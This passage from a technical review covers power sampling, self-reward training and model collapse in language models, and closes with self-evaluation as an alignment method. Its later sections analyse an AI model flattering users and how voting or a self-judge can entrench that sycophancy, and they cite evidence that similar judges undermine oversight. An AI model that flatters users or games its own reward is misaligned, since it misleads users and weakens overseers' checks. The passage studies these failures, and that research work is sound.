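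Responses get higher weights when the model is more confident at each step of generating them. If the model is choosing between two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the multiplier at power 4 is 0.66, compared with 0.125 if the tokens are equally likely. A single uncertain step can therefore cut a response's relative weight by a factor of five. To stop a few responses from dominating immediately, Azizi and colleagues raise the power gradually from 1 to 4 over the first 100 tokens.

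On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-7B, the method solved 71.5% of problems, compared with 70.6% for Metropolis-Hastings and 67.0% for choosing the most probable of 64 finished responses. It took 1.6 times as long as ordinary sampling, while Metropolis-Hastings took 28 times as long. The method still generates 64 responses, but a graphics processor can generate them in parallel.

### Whether the samplers reach the power distribution

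All three methods would sample exactly from the power distribution if they had unlimited computation. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that with practical amounts of computation, the methods mostly search for likely text instead.

As the sharpening power increased, 400-step Metropolis-Hastings runs behaved more like a simple hill climber that ignores the proposal probabilities $q$. The sampler accepted new text almost entirely because it had a higher probability, then kept that text instead of exploring.

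The objection to rollouts is that averaging eight of them can amount to using only the likeliest one. Suppose two rollouts have log-probabilities of −100 and −110. At power 4, the estimate multiplies that difference by three, so the likelier rollout counts about ten trillion times as much as the other.

In sequential Monte Carlo with 64 responses, the effective sample size fell to about 8 within 64 tokens of each resampling. By the end, the surviving responses had only six distinct beginnings among them. Azizi and colleagues report a milder form of this problem. With gradual sharpening, about 14 of the 64 responses had descendants after a typical resampling, and each further resampling leaves fewer of the original responses with descendants.

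If the samplers had converged, changing the power should change their output. Talwar and colleagues found that on one MATH-500 problem, the log-probabilities of responses from sequential Monte Carlo stayed in nearly the same narrow band at powers 1.5, 2 and 4. The evidence from accuracy is mixed. Karan and Du found little change above power 2, while Ji and colleagues got their best results at powers of 4 or 5 and worse results at 8.

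To test whether the exact weights matter, Talwar and colleagues built a cruder method, best-of-N with resampling. It generates 16 responses at a low temperature. Every 64 tokens, it keeps the four with the highest log-probability and copies them to bring the total back to 16.

### Training a model to match the distribution

A sampler's failure to converge says nothing about whether the power distribution is worth reaching. Talwar and colleagues therefore fine-tuned models to generate from it directly, with a method they call Power-RLOO. The training minimises

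$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \alpha \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. The second term rewards text that the base model finds likely, and the first penalises the new model for concentrating too much on particular responses. The loss equals the divergence of $\pi_\theta$ from the power distribution minus a constant, so it is lowest when the two match.

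The model generates 32 responses for each prompt. Training makes a token more likely if the text from that point on has a lower loss than in the other responses. This comparison is the "leave-one-out" in the method's name. The model samples at temperature $1/\alpha$ from the start, so it has to learn only the lookahead factor. Training moves through powers of 1.5, 2, 3 and 4, with 200 steps at each.

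The constant in the loss is unknown, so a falling loss shows that the model is getting closer to the power distribution but not how close it is. On the MATH-500 problem mentioned above, Power-RLOO's responses became more probable as the power rose, as they should.

The table compares accuracy at power 4. Ordinary best-of-N here chooses the finished response with the highest average log-probability per token.

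| Model and benchmark | Low temperature | Sequential Monte Carlo | Best-of-N | Best-of-N with resampling | Power-RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 63.1% | 70.6% | 67.2% | 70.0% | failed |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 75.4% | 76.9% | 77.0% | 76.9% | 78.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 41.7% | 46.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 31.4% | 31.9% | 32.2% | 29.7% | failed |
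| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GPQA | 35.1% | 35.8% | 36.5% | 32.6% | 41.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 29.4% | 28.0% | 28.7% | 26.5% | 29.2% |

On MATH-500, best-of-N with resampling, a simplified form of sequential Monte Carlo, came within a point of the full method for every model. Ordinary best-of-N recovered only about half of the gain over low temperature for Qwen2.5-7B, and less than half for Phi. So the exact weights seem to matter little, but replacing weak partial responses helps. Azizi and colleagues found something similar with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Without resampling, their method's accuracy fell from 76.2% to 72.6%, close to the 71.4% of ordinary best-of-64. On GPQA, however, resampling by log-probability did worse than a low temperature alone.

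Power-RLOO had the best score on both benchmarks for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, though its lead over low-temperature sampling on GPQA was only about 12 of 198 questions, from a single training run. Phi gained about two points on MATH-500 and did not improve on GPQA. In Talwar and colleagues' table, Power-RLOO scores higher than best-of-N on GPQA for both models on which the training succeeded, although they write that best-of-N did better.

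Power-RLOO collapsed into very short responses with Qwen2.5-7B, which had no instruction training. The power distribution favours short text for the same reason that exact search in machine translation favours empty output. The imperfect samplers avoided the collapse because they stayed further from their target. The instruction-tuned models avoided it too, apparently because their existing tendencies in response length were strong enough.

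For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH-500, training with mild sharpening (power 1.5) raised coverage at large numbers of samples above the base model's, while higher powers reduced it. Talwar and colleagues take this as evidence that mild sharpening brings out correct reasoning that the base model rarely produces. A small increase in the power can do this by taking probability from unlikely errors, as it does for the answer 18 in the arithmetic problem.

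Their coverage curve for sequential Monte Carlo is much lower, but it counts responses from a single run, which share most of their text. Azizi and colleagues ran the sampler separately for each response, so their finding of about 98% coverage with 16 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B doesn't conflict with the lower curve.

### Evidence from better samplers

Other groups report that improving the sampler does raise accuracy. Their figures are best compared within each paper because the baselines differ. With ordinary sampling, Qwen2.5-7B scores 49.8% on MATH-500 in Karan and Du's tests and 39.0% in Talwar and colleagues'.

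Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, keep the Metropolis-Hastings procedure but change where it cuts the text. (Their paper shares its main title with Karan and Du's, and they are not the Zhou, Zhu and colleagues who studied certainty scores.) If a model chooses its method of proof within the first 20 tokens of a 1,000-token response, a uniformly random cut falls early enough to change that choice only about 2% of the time, so most rewrites change details of the same argument. Zhou and colleagues favour positions where the entropy of the next-token distribution has just jumped, a sign that several continuations are plausible. When they resampled from such positions, 63% of the final answers were distinct, compared with 47% for positions with the smallest jumps.

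With these cuts, accuracy on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 67.4% to 71.9%. The sampler also beat low-temperature best-of-N in five of six combinations of model and benchmark, even though best-of-N got at least as many tokens, counting the sampler's rejected rewrites. This is evidence that ordinary best-of-N can't replace a good sampler at equal compute. But this best-of-N chose only among finished responses, so the test does not cover the resampling variant that came closest to sequential Monte Carlo.

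The improvement also doesn't show that the sampler reached the power distribution. Its responses had higher log-probabilities than those from uniform cuts, but a better search for likely text would have the same effect.

In *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply*, Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a fault in the sampler's original implementation. The implementation rewrites text only up to the current length, so if one rewrite ends early, later ones can make the response shorter but never longer. The sampler would then miss its target distribution no matter how long it ran. They fixed this by letting every rewrite use the full length allowed.

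Several chains of rewrites can also run at different powers, with neighbouring chains sometimes swapping responses. The low-power chains explore. A swap is certain if the lower-power chain has the more probable response, and otherwise its chance depends on the difference in log-probability. With Qwen3-8B, the chains with swaps scored 88.0% on MATH-500 and 60.1% on GPQA. The same number of chains without swaps scored 86.0% and 57.6%, and a single chain with the same token budget scored 85.6% and 59.1%. The version without swaps chose its answer by total log-probability, which favours short responses, so its lower scores may be partly due to the selection rule.

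The original method helps newer models less when they already reason well. In the same tests, it lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 83.9% to 82.2% but raised its accuracy on HumanEval from 84.9% to 90.7%. Ji and colleagues gained only one point on MATH-500 with a model already trained with reinforcement learning.

When a program can compare the answers, majority voting is a strong alternative. Ji and colleagues found that a vote over 16 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right 78.9% of the time on MATH-500, three percentage points more than their own sampler. With Qwen2.5-7B, the sampler did better. Voting can also be combined with sampling. Theodoropoulos and colleagues found that a vote across the swapping chains beat the response from the highest-power chain on all three benchmarks, for both Qwen3 models they tested this way.

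## Training a model on its own selections

Voting, scoring and repeated sampling all require extra computation for each new question. Training can do the extra computation once, in advance. Suppose someone draws 50 responses to each of 10,000 prompts, keeps the best of each 50 by some self-reward, and trains the model to write responses like those. The sampling takes 500,000 responses. If the trained model then does as well with one response as the old model did with the best of 50, it saves 49 responses on every later question. After about 10,200 questions, it has saved as many responses as the sampling used, not counting the computation for the training itself.

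Self-reward errors can also do more damage in training than at inference, where choosing a wrong response affects only that answer. Training on a wrong response changes the weights, which also determine the model's responses to other questions. In many methods, the updated model then generates and scores the next round of responses.

### Two algorithms and their guarantees

Huang and colleagues analyse two ways to train toward a self-reward. The simpler one is SFT-Sharpening, where SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning. For each of $n$ prompts, it keeps the response that best-of-N selects by self-reward, $y_i^{\text{BoN}}$. It then looks for the model that makes the kept responses most probable:

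$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi(y_i^{\text{BoN}} \mid x_i)$$

Here $\Pi$ is the set of models that the training could produce. With log-probability as the self-reward and $N = N^\star \ln(2/\delta)$ draws per prompt, the share of prompts on which the trained model gives the base model's most likely response a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is at most about

$$\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\rho)}{\delta\, n} + \frac{C_{\text{cov}}}{N^\star}$$

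except with a small probability $\rho$. More prompts shrink the first term, and more draws per prompt shrink the second. For a fixed $\delta$, the total number of responses this requires matches the lower bound for sharpening, apart from logarithmic factors.

The guarantee has two conditions. First, the model must produce the most likely response often enough for sampling to find it, which the coverage coefficient $C_{\text{cov}}$ measures. Second, the set $\Pi$ must contain a model that reproduces the outcome of best-of-N in a single draw. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this second condition can fail.

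Their other algorithm, RLHF-Sharpening, takes its name from reinforcement learning from human feedback but replaces the human feedback with the self-reward. It looks for the model that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from the base model, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving. With log-probability as the self-reward, the best solution is the power distribution with $\alpha = 1 + 1/\beta$, so $\beta = 1/3$ gives $\alpha = 4$.

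In its basic form, this algorithm needs only two responses per prompt, but more prompts. It adjusts the model until the two responses' relative probability has changed by the amount set by their self-rewards. In the invented arithmetic problem, the terse wrong response starts out three times as probable as any one of the right ones. At a penalty of 1/3, training should make it 81 times as probable as any one of them.

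Reinforcement learning has more trouble with near-ties than SFT-Sharpening does. If the best response is only 1% more probable than its single rival, the probabilities must be raised to a power of about 221 to give it 90% of the total. SFT-Sharpening keeps the more probable response whenever it draws both, however small the difference. The theorem for reinforcement learning therefore assumes a minimum margin between the most likely response and all others. But a version of reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unfamiliar responses no longer depends on the coverage coefficient. For one simple class of models, this version needs exponentially fewer samples than SFT-Sharpening in the worst cases.

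Huang and colleagues tested only SFT-Sharpening, on four combinations of model and task where best-of-N had looked promising. They drew 50 responses per prompt, trained on the most probable one, and compared single random responses from the trained model with the original model's greedy responses. The gains are relative, and the spread is over three runs.

| Model and task | Gain over greedy decoding |
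|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Mini, MATH | 19.2% ± 2.4 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini, ProntoQA | 12.5% ± 1.1 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini, GSM8K | 1.8% ± 0.6 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 8.9% ± 5.6 |

Training raised Phi-3.5 Mini's accuracy on MATH from 67.6% to about 81%, assuming greedy decoding scored the same here as in the selection tests. Selecting the best of 50 responses by log-probability had reached only 74.3%, and a model that only imitates those selections should not beat them, so something else must have contributed. One possible factor is the choice of checkpoint (a saved state of the model during training), since the table reports the best one from each run, and finding it requires an answer key. Mistral-7B rose only from 23% to about 25%, well below the 29% that selection achieved. Its accuracy dropped sharply at first and took about 90% of the training to recover.

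### Rewarding the majority answer

The reward can come from a majority vote instead of log-probability. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method. The name stands for "test-time reinforcement learning", because the model can train on the questions it has to answer, without being given the correct answers. The training repeats three steps.

1. Take a majority vote over several responses from the current model.
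2. Give each response a reward of 1 if it ends in the winning answer and 0 otherwise.
3. Update the model to make the rewarded responses more likely.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out where this leads. Let $\pi_k$ be the current model, and suppose that one round of training maximises the reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from $\pi_k$. Define

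$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_k(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this into the objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the optimum. Since the reward is either 1 or 0, a winning answer with probability $p$ moves to

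$$p' = \frac{p\, e^{1/\beta}}{p\, e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

In the arithmetic problem, 18 has a probability of 40%. With $\beta = 0.5$, the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ is about 7.39, so 18 rises to 2.96/3.56, or 83%, and 20 falls from 30% to 0.30/3.56, or 8%. The calculation doesn't use the answer key, so if 20 were right, the model's accuracy on this prompt would drop from 30% to 8% in one round. A second round would take 18 to 97% and 20 to about 1%.

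The probabilities of the eight ways of reaching 18 all grow by the same factor, so in theory the model settles on one answer but keeps its different ways of reaching it. Training on log-probability would instead push it toward the single terse response.

The convergence theorem of He and colleagues extends this to many rounds. If the same answer wins every vote and each update makes real progress, the probability of that answer tends to one. As it gets close to one, the total probability of the other answers shrinks by a constant factor per round. That factor equals $e^{-1/\beta}$ (0.14 in the example) only if every round reaches its optimum. Ordinary training takes one small step per round, so it converges more slowly.

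They checked this by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on one problem at a time, with votes of 1,024 responses. On four problems, the winning answer's share of the responses rose from between 7% and 15% to at least 98.5% after 50 steps, and the winner never changed. Practical training uses much smaller votes, often of eight responses, so early rounds on the arithmetic problem would often reward the answer 20.

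### Rewarding confidence

Unlike a vote, a confidence score can also serve as a reward on prompts with free-form answers. Zhao, Kang and colleagues, who include the inventors of self-certainty, used it as the reward in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025). When He and colleagues compared rewards on mathematics problems, self-certainty was among the most stable. The trained model's accuracy hardly changed when they varied the number of responses per prompt, but training also improved it little.

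Other methods reward low entropy. Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026), in *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?*, separate two penalties that such a reward can combine. Rewarding low total entropy across all tokens penalises both uncertainty and length, because every extra token adds to the total. Rewarding low average entropy removes the penalty on length. As a control, they also used a reward that depended only on length. The table gives overall accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, and the last column shows results from training with an answer key.

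| Model | Before training | Low total entropy | Low average entropy | Short length only | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 42.7% | 52.2% | 51.2% | 52.7% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.0% | 60.7% | 55.7% | 63.1% | 62.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.9% | collapsed | collapsed | collapsed | 26.4% |

Entropy training appears to raise Qwen3-8B's score by almost 20 points, but simply rewarding short responses raised it by 22. The gain is therefore weak evidence that the model's confidence identifies correct reasoning. Before training, the 8B model also scored slightly lower than the 1.7B model, which would be odd if the test measured only mathematical ability. A likely explanation is that these models often hit the length limit before giving an answer, and training taught them to finish within it.

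The results also depended on having some correct answers. Every self-reward eventually ruined the model, so Zhang and colleagues stopped each run at its best accuracy on a validation set. Without an answer key, they would not have known when to stop. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got worse from the start under every self-reward, so it had no good stopping point.

### Early gains and later collapse

The same rise and fall appeared when He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems from the DAPO-17k collection. On three sets of competition problems, training by majority vote at first matched or beat training with an answer key. After that, the model's answers agreed with its own majority vote more and more often while its accuracy fell.

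Adjusting the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of responses per vote and the penalty for moving away from the starting model did not prevent this collapse. Even with the most stable combination, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. Models collapsed sooner with larger votes, within 180 steps for votes of 32 responses and within 220 for votes of 16, while models trained with eight or fewer lasted a full pass. A larger vote finds the most common answer more reliably, so noisy votes cannot be the main cause.

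The convergence theorem does not fully explain the collapse either. It predicts that the model settles on the answer to each prompt that was most common at the start, so accuracy on the training prompts should approach the modal-hit rate and stay there. But He and colleagues report models whose reward accuracy, the share of responses that receive the same reward from the vote as from the answer key, fell below 1%. For that to happen, the model must consistently give a wrong answer to nearly every prompt, including those where its most common answer used to be right. Training on some prompts must therefore have changed the answers to others. The theorem leaves out this effect because it treats each prompt separately.

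The kind of damage depends on the reward. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made responses ever shorter, for the same reason that exact search in translation returned empty output. Rewarding low average entropy or high average log-probability made responses repetitive. Models rewarded by voting or self-certainty declined more slowly, and with good tuning neither reward caused collapse within one pass.

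Training was more stable on small sets of problems. He et al. trained on between 32 and 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps of 32 problems each, so the model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set and about once in the largest. With 128 problems or fewer, training stayed stable. With 512 or more, wrong answers began to win the majority vote among the model's own answers. The contrast between 32 and 512 problems held in all three repetitions. Training on the 40 problems of the AMC 2023 competition also remained stable, and accuracy rose on those problems and on the separate AIME 2024 set.

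They suggest that a model can adapt to a few problems through small, local changes, while a large set forces a general change in behaviour. To support this, they report that the model trained on 512 problems moved about twice as far from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, as the one trained on 32. But the result covers only 600 steps, and the most stable run on the full data also lasted more than 600 steps before it collapsed.

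### The collapse step as a measure of the starting model

Models differ widely in how long they can train on majority-vote rewards before failing. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a Qwen model trained on another model's reasoning, kept its reward accuracy above 80% throughout. He et al. propose the "model collapse step", the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%, as a quick test of how much a model would gain from reinforcement learning with an answer key.

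Across seven models, those that collapsed later tended to gain more from such training. The step at which a model collapsed predicted its gain better than the difference between its coverage and single-response accuracy did. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, the models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps. Measuring the collapse step used 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for the full training runs it was meant to replace.

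He and colleagues also say that the test needs no correct answers, but their definition contradicts this, because reward accuracy is measured by comparing the vote's rewards with those from the answer key. A user without answers would need another sign of collapse, such as near-total agreement among the responses. Seven models is also a small sample, and size complicates the interpretation, because Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed sooner than Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and the 8-billion-parameter version of another model collapsed about 40 steps before the 3-billion-parameter version.

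### Self-rewards compared with an answer key

When models are trained with different procedures, it is hard to tell whether a difference in results comes from the reward or the procedure. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) kept the procedure the same and changed only the objective. One version rewarded responses for their log-probability under the base model, and another rewarded correct answers. The table gives the accuracy of single responses, with power sampling by Metropolis-Hastings at power 4 for comparison.

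| Model and benchmark | Base model | Power sampling | Log-probability reward, best checkpoint | Log-probability reward, last checkpoint | Answer key, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 58.3% | 65.8% | 63.5% | 19.6% | 66.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 38.2% | 46.3% | 40.9% | 1.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 29.5% | 27.6% | 35.4% | 12.0% | 40.9% |
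| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, HMMT 2025 | 9.4% | 6.9% | 13.6% | 4.9% | 16.6% |

The log-probability reward rose throughout training even while accuracy collapsed, so the problem was the reward rather than the optimiser. Mittal and colleagues attribute most of the problem to response length. When they computed log-probability over a fixed number of tokens, which removed the advantage of ending early, the last checkpoint scored 60.0% instead of 19.6% for the Qwen model on MATH-500, and 44.5% instead of 1.9% for Llama.

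Milder sharpening also avoided the collapse. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, trained to match the power distribution, scored 35.2% on AIME 2024 at the last checkpoint with power 1.25, but only 23.0% with power 4. Combining sharpening with rewards for correct answers added little. With a strong reward, the model scored 45.3% without sharpening, 44.2% at power 1.25 and 40.1% at power 4.

The advantage of training with an answer key is unsurprising, because the key supplies information that a self-reward lacks, but it did not hold on every test. Beam search on the untrained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 69.2% on MATH-500, more than any of the training methods in the table. On a set of science problems, power sampling scored 30.7%, compared with 27.2% for the model trained with the answer key. The answer key's lead was clearest on the hardest problems, those from AIME 2024, but that test has only 30 questions.

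Having the model check its own answers can give a better training signal than probability, at least when checking is easy. He et al. trained two small Qwen3 models on Countdown, a puzzle where the goal is to combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Each model graded its own expressions, and those grades were its only reward. Accuracy rose more than with average log-probability as the reward, and did not collapse. The grades became less reliable around step 200, as training led to wrong expressions that passed the self-checks, but their reliability then recovered.

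He et al. class this as an external reward, but the grades come from the same model, so they are a self-reward by Huang et al.'s definition. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model improved with only one of the two grading prompts, which spelled out each check in detail. The instruction-tuned version improved with both, from above 60% to over 80%.

### Does self-training do more than sharpen?

Most of the evidence from single problems points to sharpening. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with average log-probability as the reward. On 22 of them, training only made the model more confident and didn't change whether its greedy answer was correct. The answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. The outcome depended mainly on whether the highest-scoring response was usually correct.

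Another experiment seems harder to explain this way. He and colleagues chose six problems on which the highest-scoring response was mostly wrong and trained the model on each one separately. The model's answers to two problems outside the training changed from wrong to right, so training on wrong answers had apparently taught it something useful.

But these two test problems were the same two that had changed from wrong to right when the model trained on them directly, so its highest-scoring responses to them were already known to be mostly correct. If training on one problem makes the model favor its most likely responses on other problems too, these two should improve. The experiment therefore shows that sharpening spreads from one prompt to another, but it doesn't show that the model has learned new mathematics. Testing on randomly chosen problems, including some that the model already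 answered correctly, would show whether the spread helps more often than it hurts.

The gains from wrong majority votes need a similar check. He et al. selected 32 problems on which a vote of 64 responses was wrong and the winning answer had more than 40% of the votes. The votes were always wrong, yet after 100 steps of training on these problems, accuracy rose on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. The model cannot have gained from the answers themselves. The rise could come from general sharpening, or from learning to finish in time or to write answers in the expected format. Some models improve when the rewards are random, so a gain of this kind does not show that the model learned any mathematics from the votes.

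The best evidence that this training does more than sharpen a model comes from comparing the trained model with the base model's majority vote. He et al. trained two models on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, using majority votes instead of an answer key, and tested them on the same problems.

| Model | Base model, vote of 32 | Base model, vote of 1,024 | Trained model, single response |
|---|---|---|---|
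| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 38.4% | 37.3% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.2% | 50.8% | 68.1% |

The accuracy of a majority vote over 1,024 responses is close to the modal-hit rate, the highest accuracy the model could reach if training only concentrated probability on its original most likely answer to each problem. The larger model exceeded that limit by 17 points, or about five problems. On some problems, training must therefore have moved probability from the original most likely answer toward the right one, which violates the convergence theorem's assumption that the most likely answer stays the same.

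How this happened is less clear. Learning the answer format does not fully explain it, because a vote over 1,024 responses can still work when many of them are unreadable. But if correct solutions were longer and more often cut off, learning to write briefly could have changed which answer won. Training on the easier problems may also have reinforced methods that helped with the harder ones, changing the votes on those problems in later rounds. That would be a real improvement over the base model's vote, made without any outside information about the answers.

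He and colleagues also conclude that the trained model can solve a broader range of problems than the base model, but their comparison does not show this. A correct answer can lose a vote among 1,024 responses and still appear in dozens of them. In that case, training made an existing solution more common. Evidence of a broader range would be the trained model solving problems that the base model missed in every sample.

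Mittal and colleagues do report coverage, but with only 16 responses per problem. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct on AIME 2024, coverage rose from 45.6% to 60.0% at the best checkpoint with the log-probability reward and to 66.7% with the answer key. Sharpening could explain these gains because the samples are so small. A correct solution that the model produces 1% of the time has a 15% chance of appearing among 16 responses. If training raises that 1% to 10%, the chance becomes 81%.

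## Self-evaluation as a means of alignment

When researchers trained models on answers the models had selected themselves, they could still check the results against an answer key. Developers usually also want an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless, but there is no answer key for whether a refusal was justified or a compliment deserved. Human judgements are slow to collect, and they become unreliable when people can't evaluate the work. A self-reward avoids both problems, but if it favours the wrong conduct, developers may have no way to detect the mistake.

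### A model that flatters in 70% of samples

Suppose a user shows a model a business plan with a serious flaw. In 70% of samples the model praises the plan, and in 30% it points out the flaw. The table shows how often the user gets flattery under different selection rules. Each judge accepts or rejects every sample, and the user gets one of the accepted samples at random.

| Selection rule | Flattery returned |
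|---|---|
| One response | 70% |
| Majority vote of 5 | 84% |
| Majority vote of 25 | 98% |
| Judge that accepts 80% of frank and 20% of flattering responses | 37% |
| Judge that accepts 60% of both | 70% |
| Judge that accepts 40% of frank and 80% of flattering responses | 82% |

Majority voting makes flattery nearly certain because flattery is the model's more common response. A judge that detects and rejects flattery roughly halves its rate, while a judge that favours flattery, as the model does, increases it.

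Training can compound these effects. Suppose the model learns to reproduce the accepted responses exactly, and the same judge then filters its new responses. With the good judge, the share of flattering responses falls from 37% after one round to 13% after two and 4% after three. With the judge that prefers flattery, it rises from 82% to 90% and then 95% over the same rounds.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, give a general condition for selection by score. Let $M(y)$ be 1 if a response has the fault in question and 0 otherwise, and let

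$$\eta(s) = P\big(M(y) = 1 \mid \text{score}(y) = s,\; x\big)$$

be the share of faulty responses among those with score $s$ on prompt $x$. The highest score among $k$ samples tends to rise as $k$ grows. If $\eta$ rises with the score, picking the highest-scoring sample therefore makes the fault more common, and more samples strengthen the effect. If $\eta$ falls with the score, the fault becomes rarer. If it is flat, selection changes nothing.

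A model acting as a judge may correctly answer "yes" when asked whether a response is flattering and still choose that response when asked which is better. The wording of the judging prompt therefore matters, because the answer to a question about a specific fault depends on the model's knowledge, while a judgment of overall quality also depends on its preferences.

### Two views of what a self-judge can add

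The optimistic view is that a model has learned more about good conduct than its ordinary responses show. Its training data includes many discussions of honesty and harm, but when it continues a conversation, it may just produce a typical reply. A judging prompt or a written principle makes it apply what it learned. If this view is right, self-evaluation should work better in models that judge responses more accurately, and it should help even when most of a model's responses are bad. Changing the principle should also change the model's behavior.

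The pessimistic view is that the judge has the same errors and values as the writer because both are the same network, so selection strengthens whatever the model already favours. This view predicts that faults which also affect the model's judgement will survive or spread, and that repeated rounds of selection will exaggerate the judge's preferences.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) provide indirect support for the pessimistic view in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes overlapped more with the judges' own. A judge is most similar to itself, so it may favor its own responses too. But the study compared different models, and a judge that favored all its own responses equally would still choose the same one among them.

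Flattery is plausibly a shared value, because the writer and the judge may both learn it from people's preferences. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) attributes the growth of sycophancy (the tendency to agree with or flatter users) to reward models that score agreement above correction. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found a weaker pattern in three collections of human preferences. The preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. A judge trained on such data might therefore prefer flattery only on some topics.

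The two views can both be right about different faults. A model may recognise insults it sometimes produces but not its own false beliefs. The experiments are most informative where they show which kind of fault self-evaluation can reduce.

### Judging a response while writing it

*RAIN* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model could make its own responses safer without further training. Its method, rewindable auto-regressive inference, lets the model evaluate a partial response and back up if the text seems likely to become harmful.

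1. Sample several short continuations of the text so far.
2. Choose one to explore, the one with the highest value of

$$v + c\,p\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum n'}}{1+n}$$

Here $v$ is the continuation's average grade so far, $p$ its probability, $n$ the number of times the search has visited it, and $\sum n'$ the total visits to all the alternatives. The constant $c$, set to 2, controls how much the search favours continuations it has rarely tried.
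3. Ask the model whether the text including this continuation is harmful. "Harmless" scores +1 and "harmful" −1. Ask again with the two options swapped, and average the scores.
4. Update the grades along the path, and make smaller updates to the grades of alternatives with a similar meaning.
5. Sample further continuations from that point, return to the start, and repeat from step 2.
6. After enough passes, permanently add the most visited continuation to the response and begin again from there.

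The table shows results on a set of sensitive questions likely to prompt harmful responses. GPT-4 judged which responses were harmless. For comparison, Li and colleagues also had each model generate 500 complete responses and pick the one it judged best. The last column shows how accurately each model identified harmful responses.

| Model | One response | Best of 500 | RAIN | Accuracy as judge |
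|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 64.4% | 64.4% | 69.3% | 52% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 81.2% | 81.7% | 86.6% | 52% |
| LLaMA 30B | 82.2% | 88.1% | 97.0% | 81% |

These models are obsolete, but the pattern fits the optimistic view. The two small models could barely judge harm and gained almost nothing from choosing among 500 responses, while the larger one could judge it and improved. RAIN's gain of about five points for the small models is weaker evidence. The percentages are consistent with a test of 202 prompts, so each gain would be only about ten prompts.

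Li and colleagues attribute the poor results of best-of-500 to the enormous number of possible texts, which random sampling can't search efficiently. But a single response from the 30B model was already harmless 82% of the time. Unless the model answered some prompts harmfully almost every time, 500 draws would nearly always include a harmless response, so the judge must have picked a harmful one instead. RAIN may do better partly because it averages many verdicts on similar text, so one mistaken verdict matters less.

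RAIN took about four times as long as ordinary generation on the larger models. It reduced helpfulness slightly in small models but not in large ones. Ten people rated 96.6% of LLaMA-2 13B's responses harmless with RAIN and 89.5% without it, in close agreement with GPT-4's ratings.

The method also improved honesty somewhat, raising LLaMA-2-chat 13B's share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA from 69.2% to 74.1%. This suggests that the model detected some popular falsehoods it would otherwise have repeated, though about a quarter of its answers were still false.

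A person has to write the judging prompt, which sets the aim, although Li and colleagues say that the model aligns itself without outside knowledge or data. When the aim was positive sentiment, the same method raised the share of positive film reviews by LLaMA 7B from 62.1% to 82.1%. The method works toward whatever standard the prompt names, provided the model can recognise text that meets it.

### Rewriting and ranking by written principles

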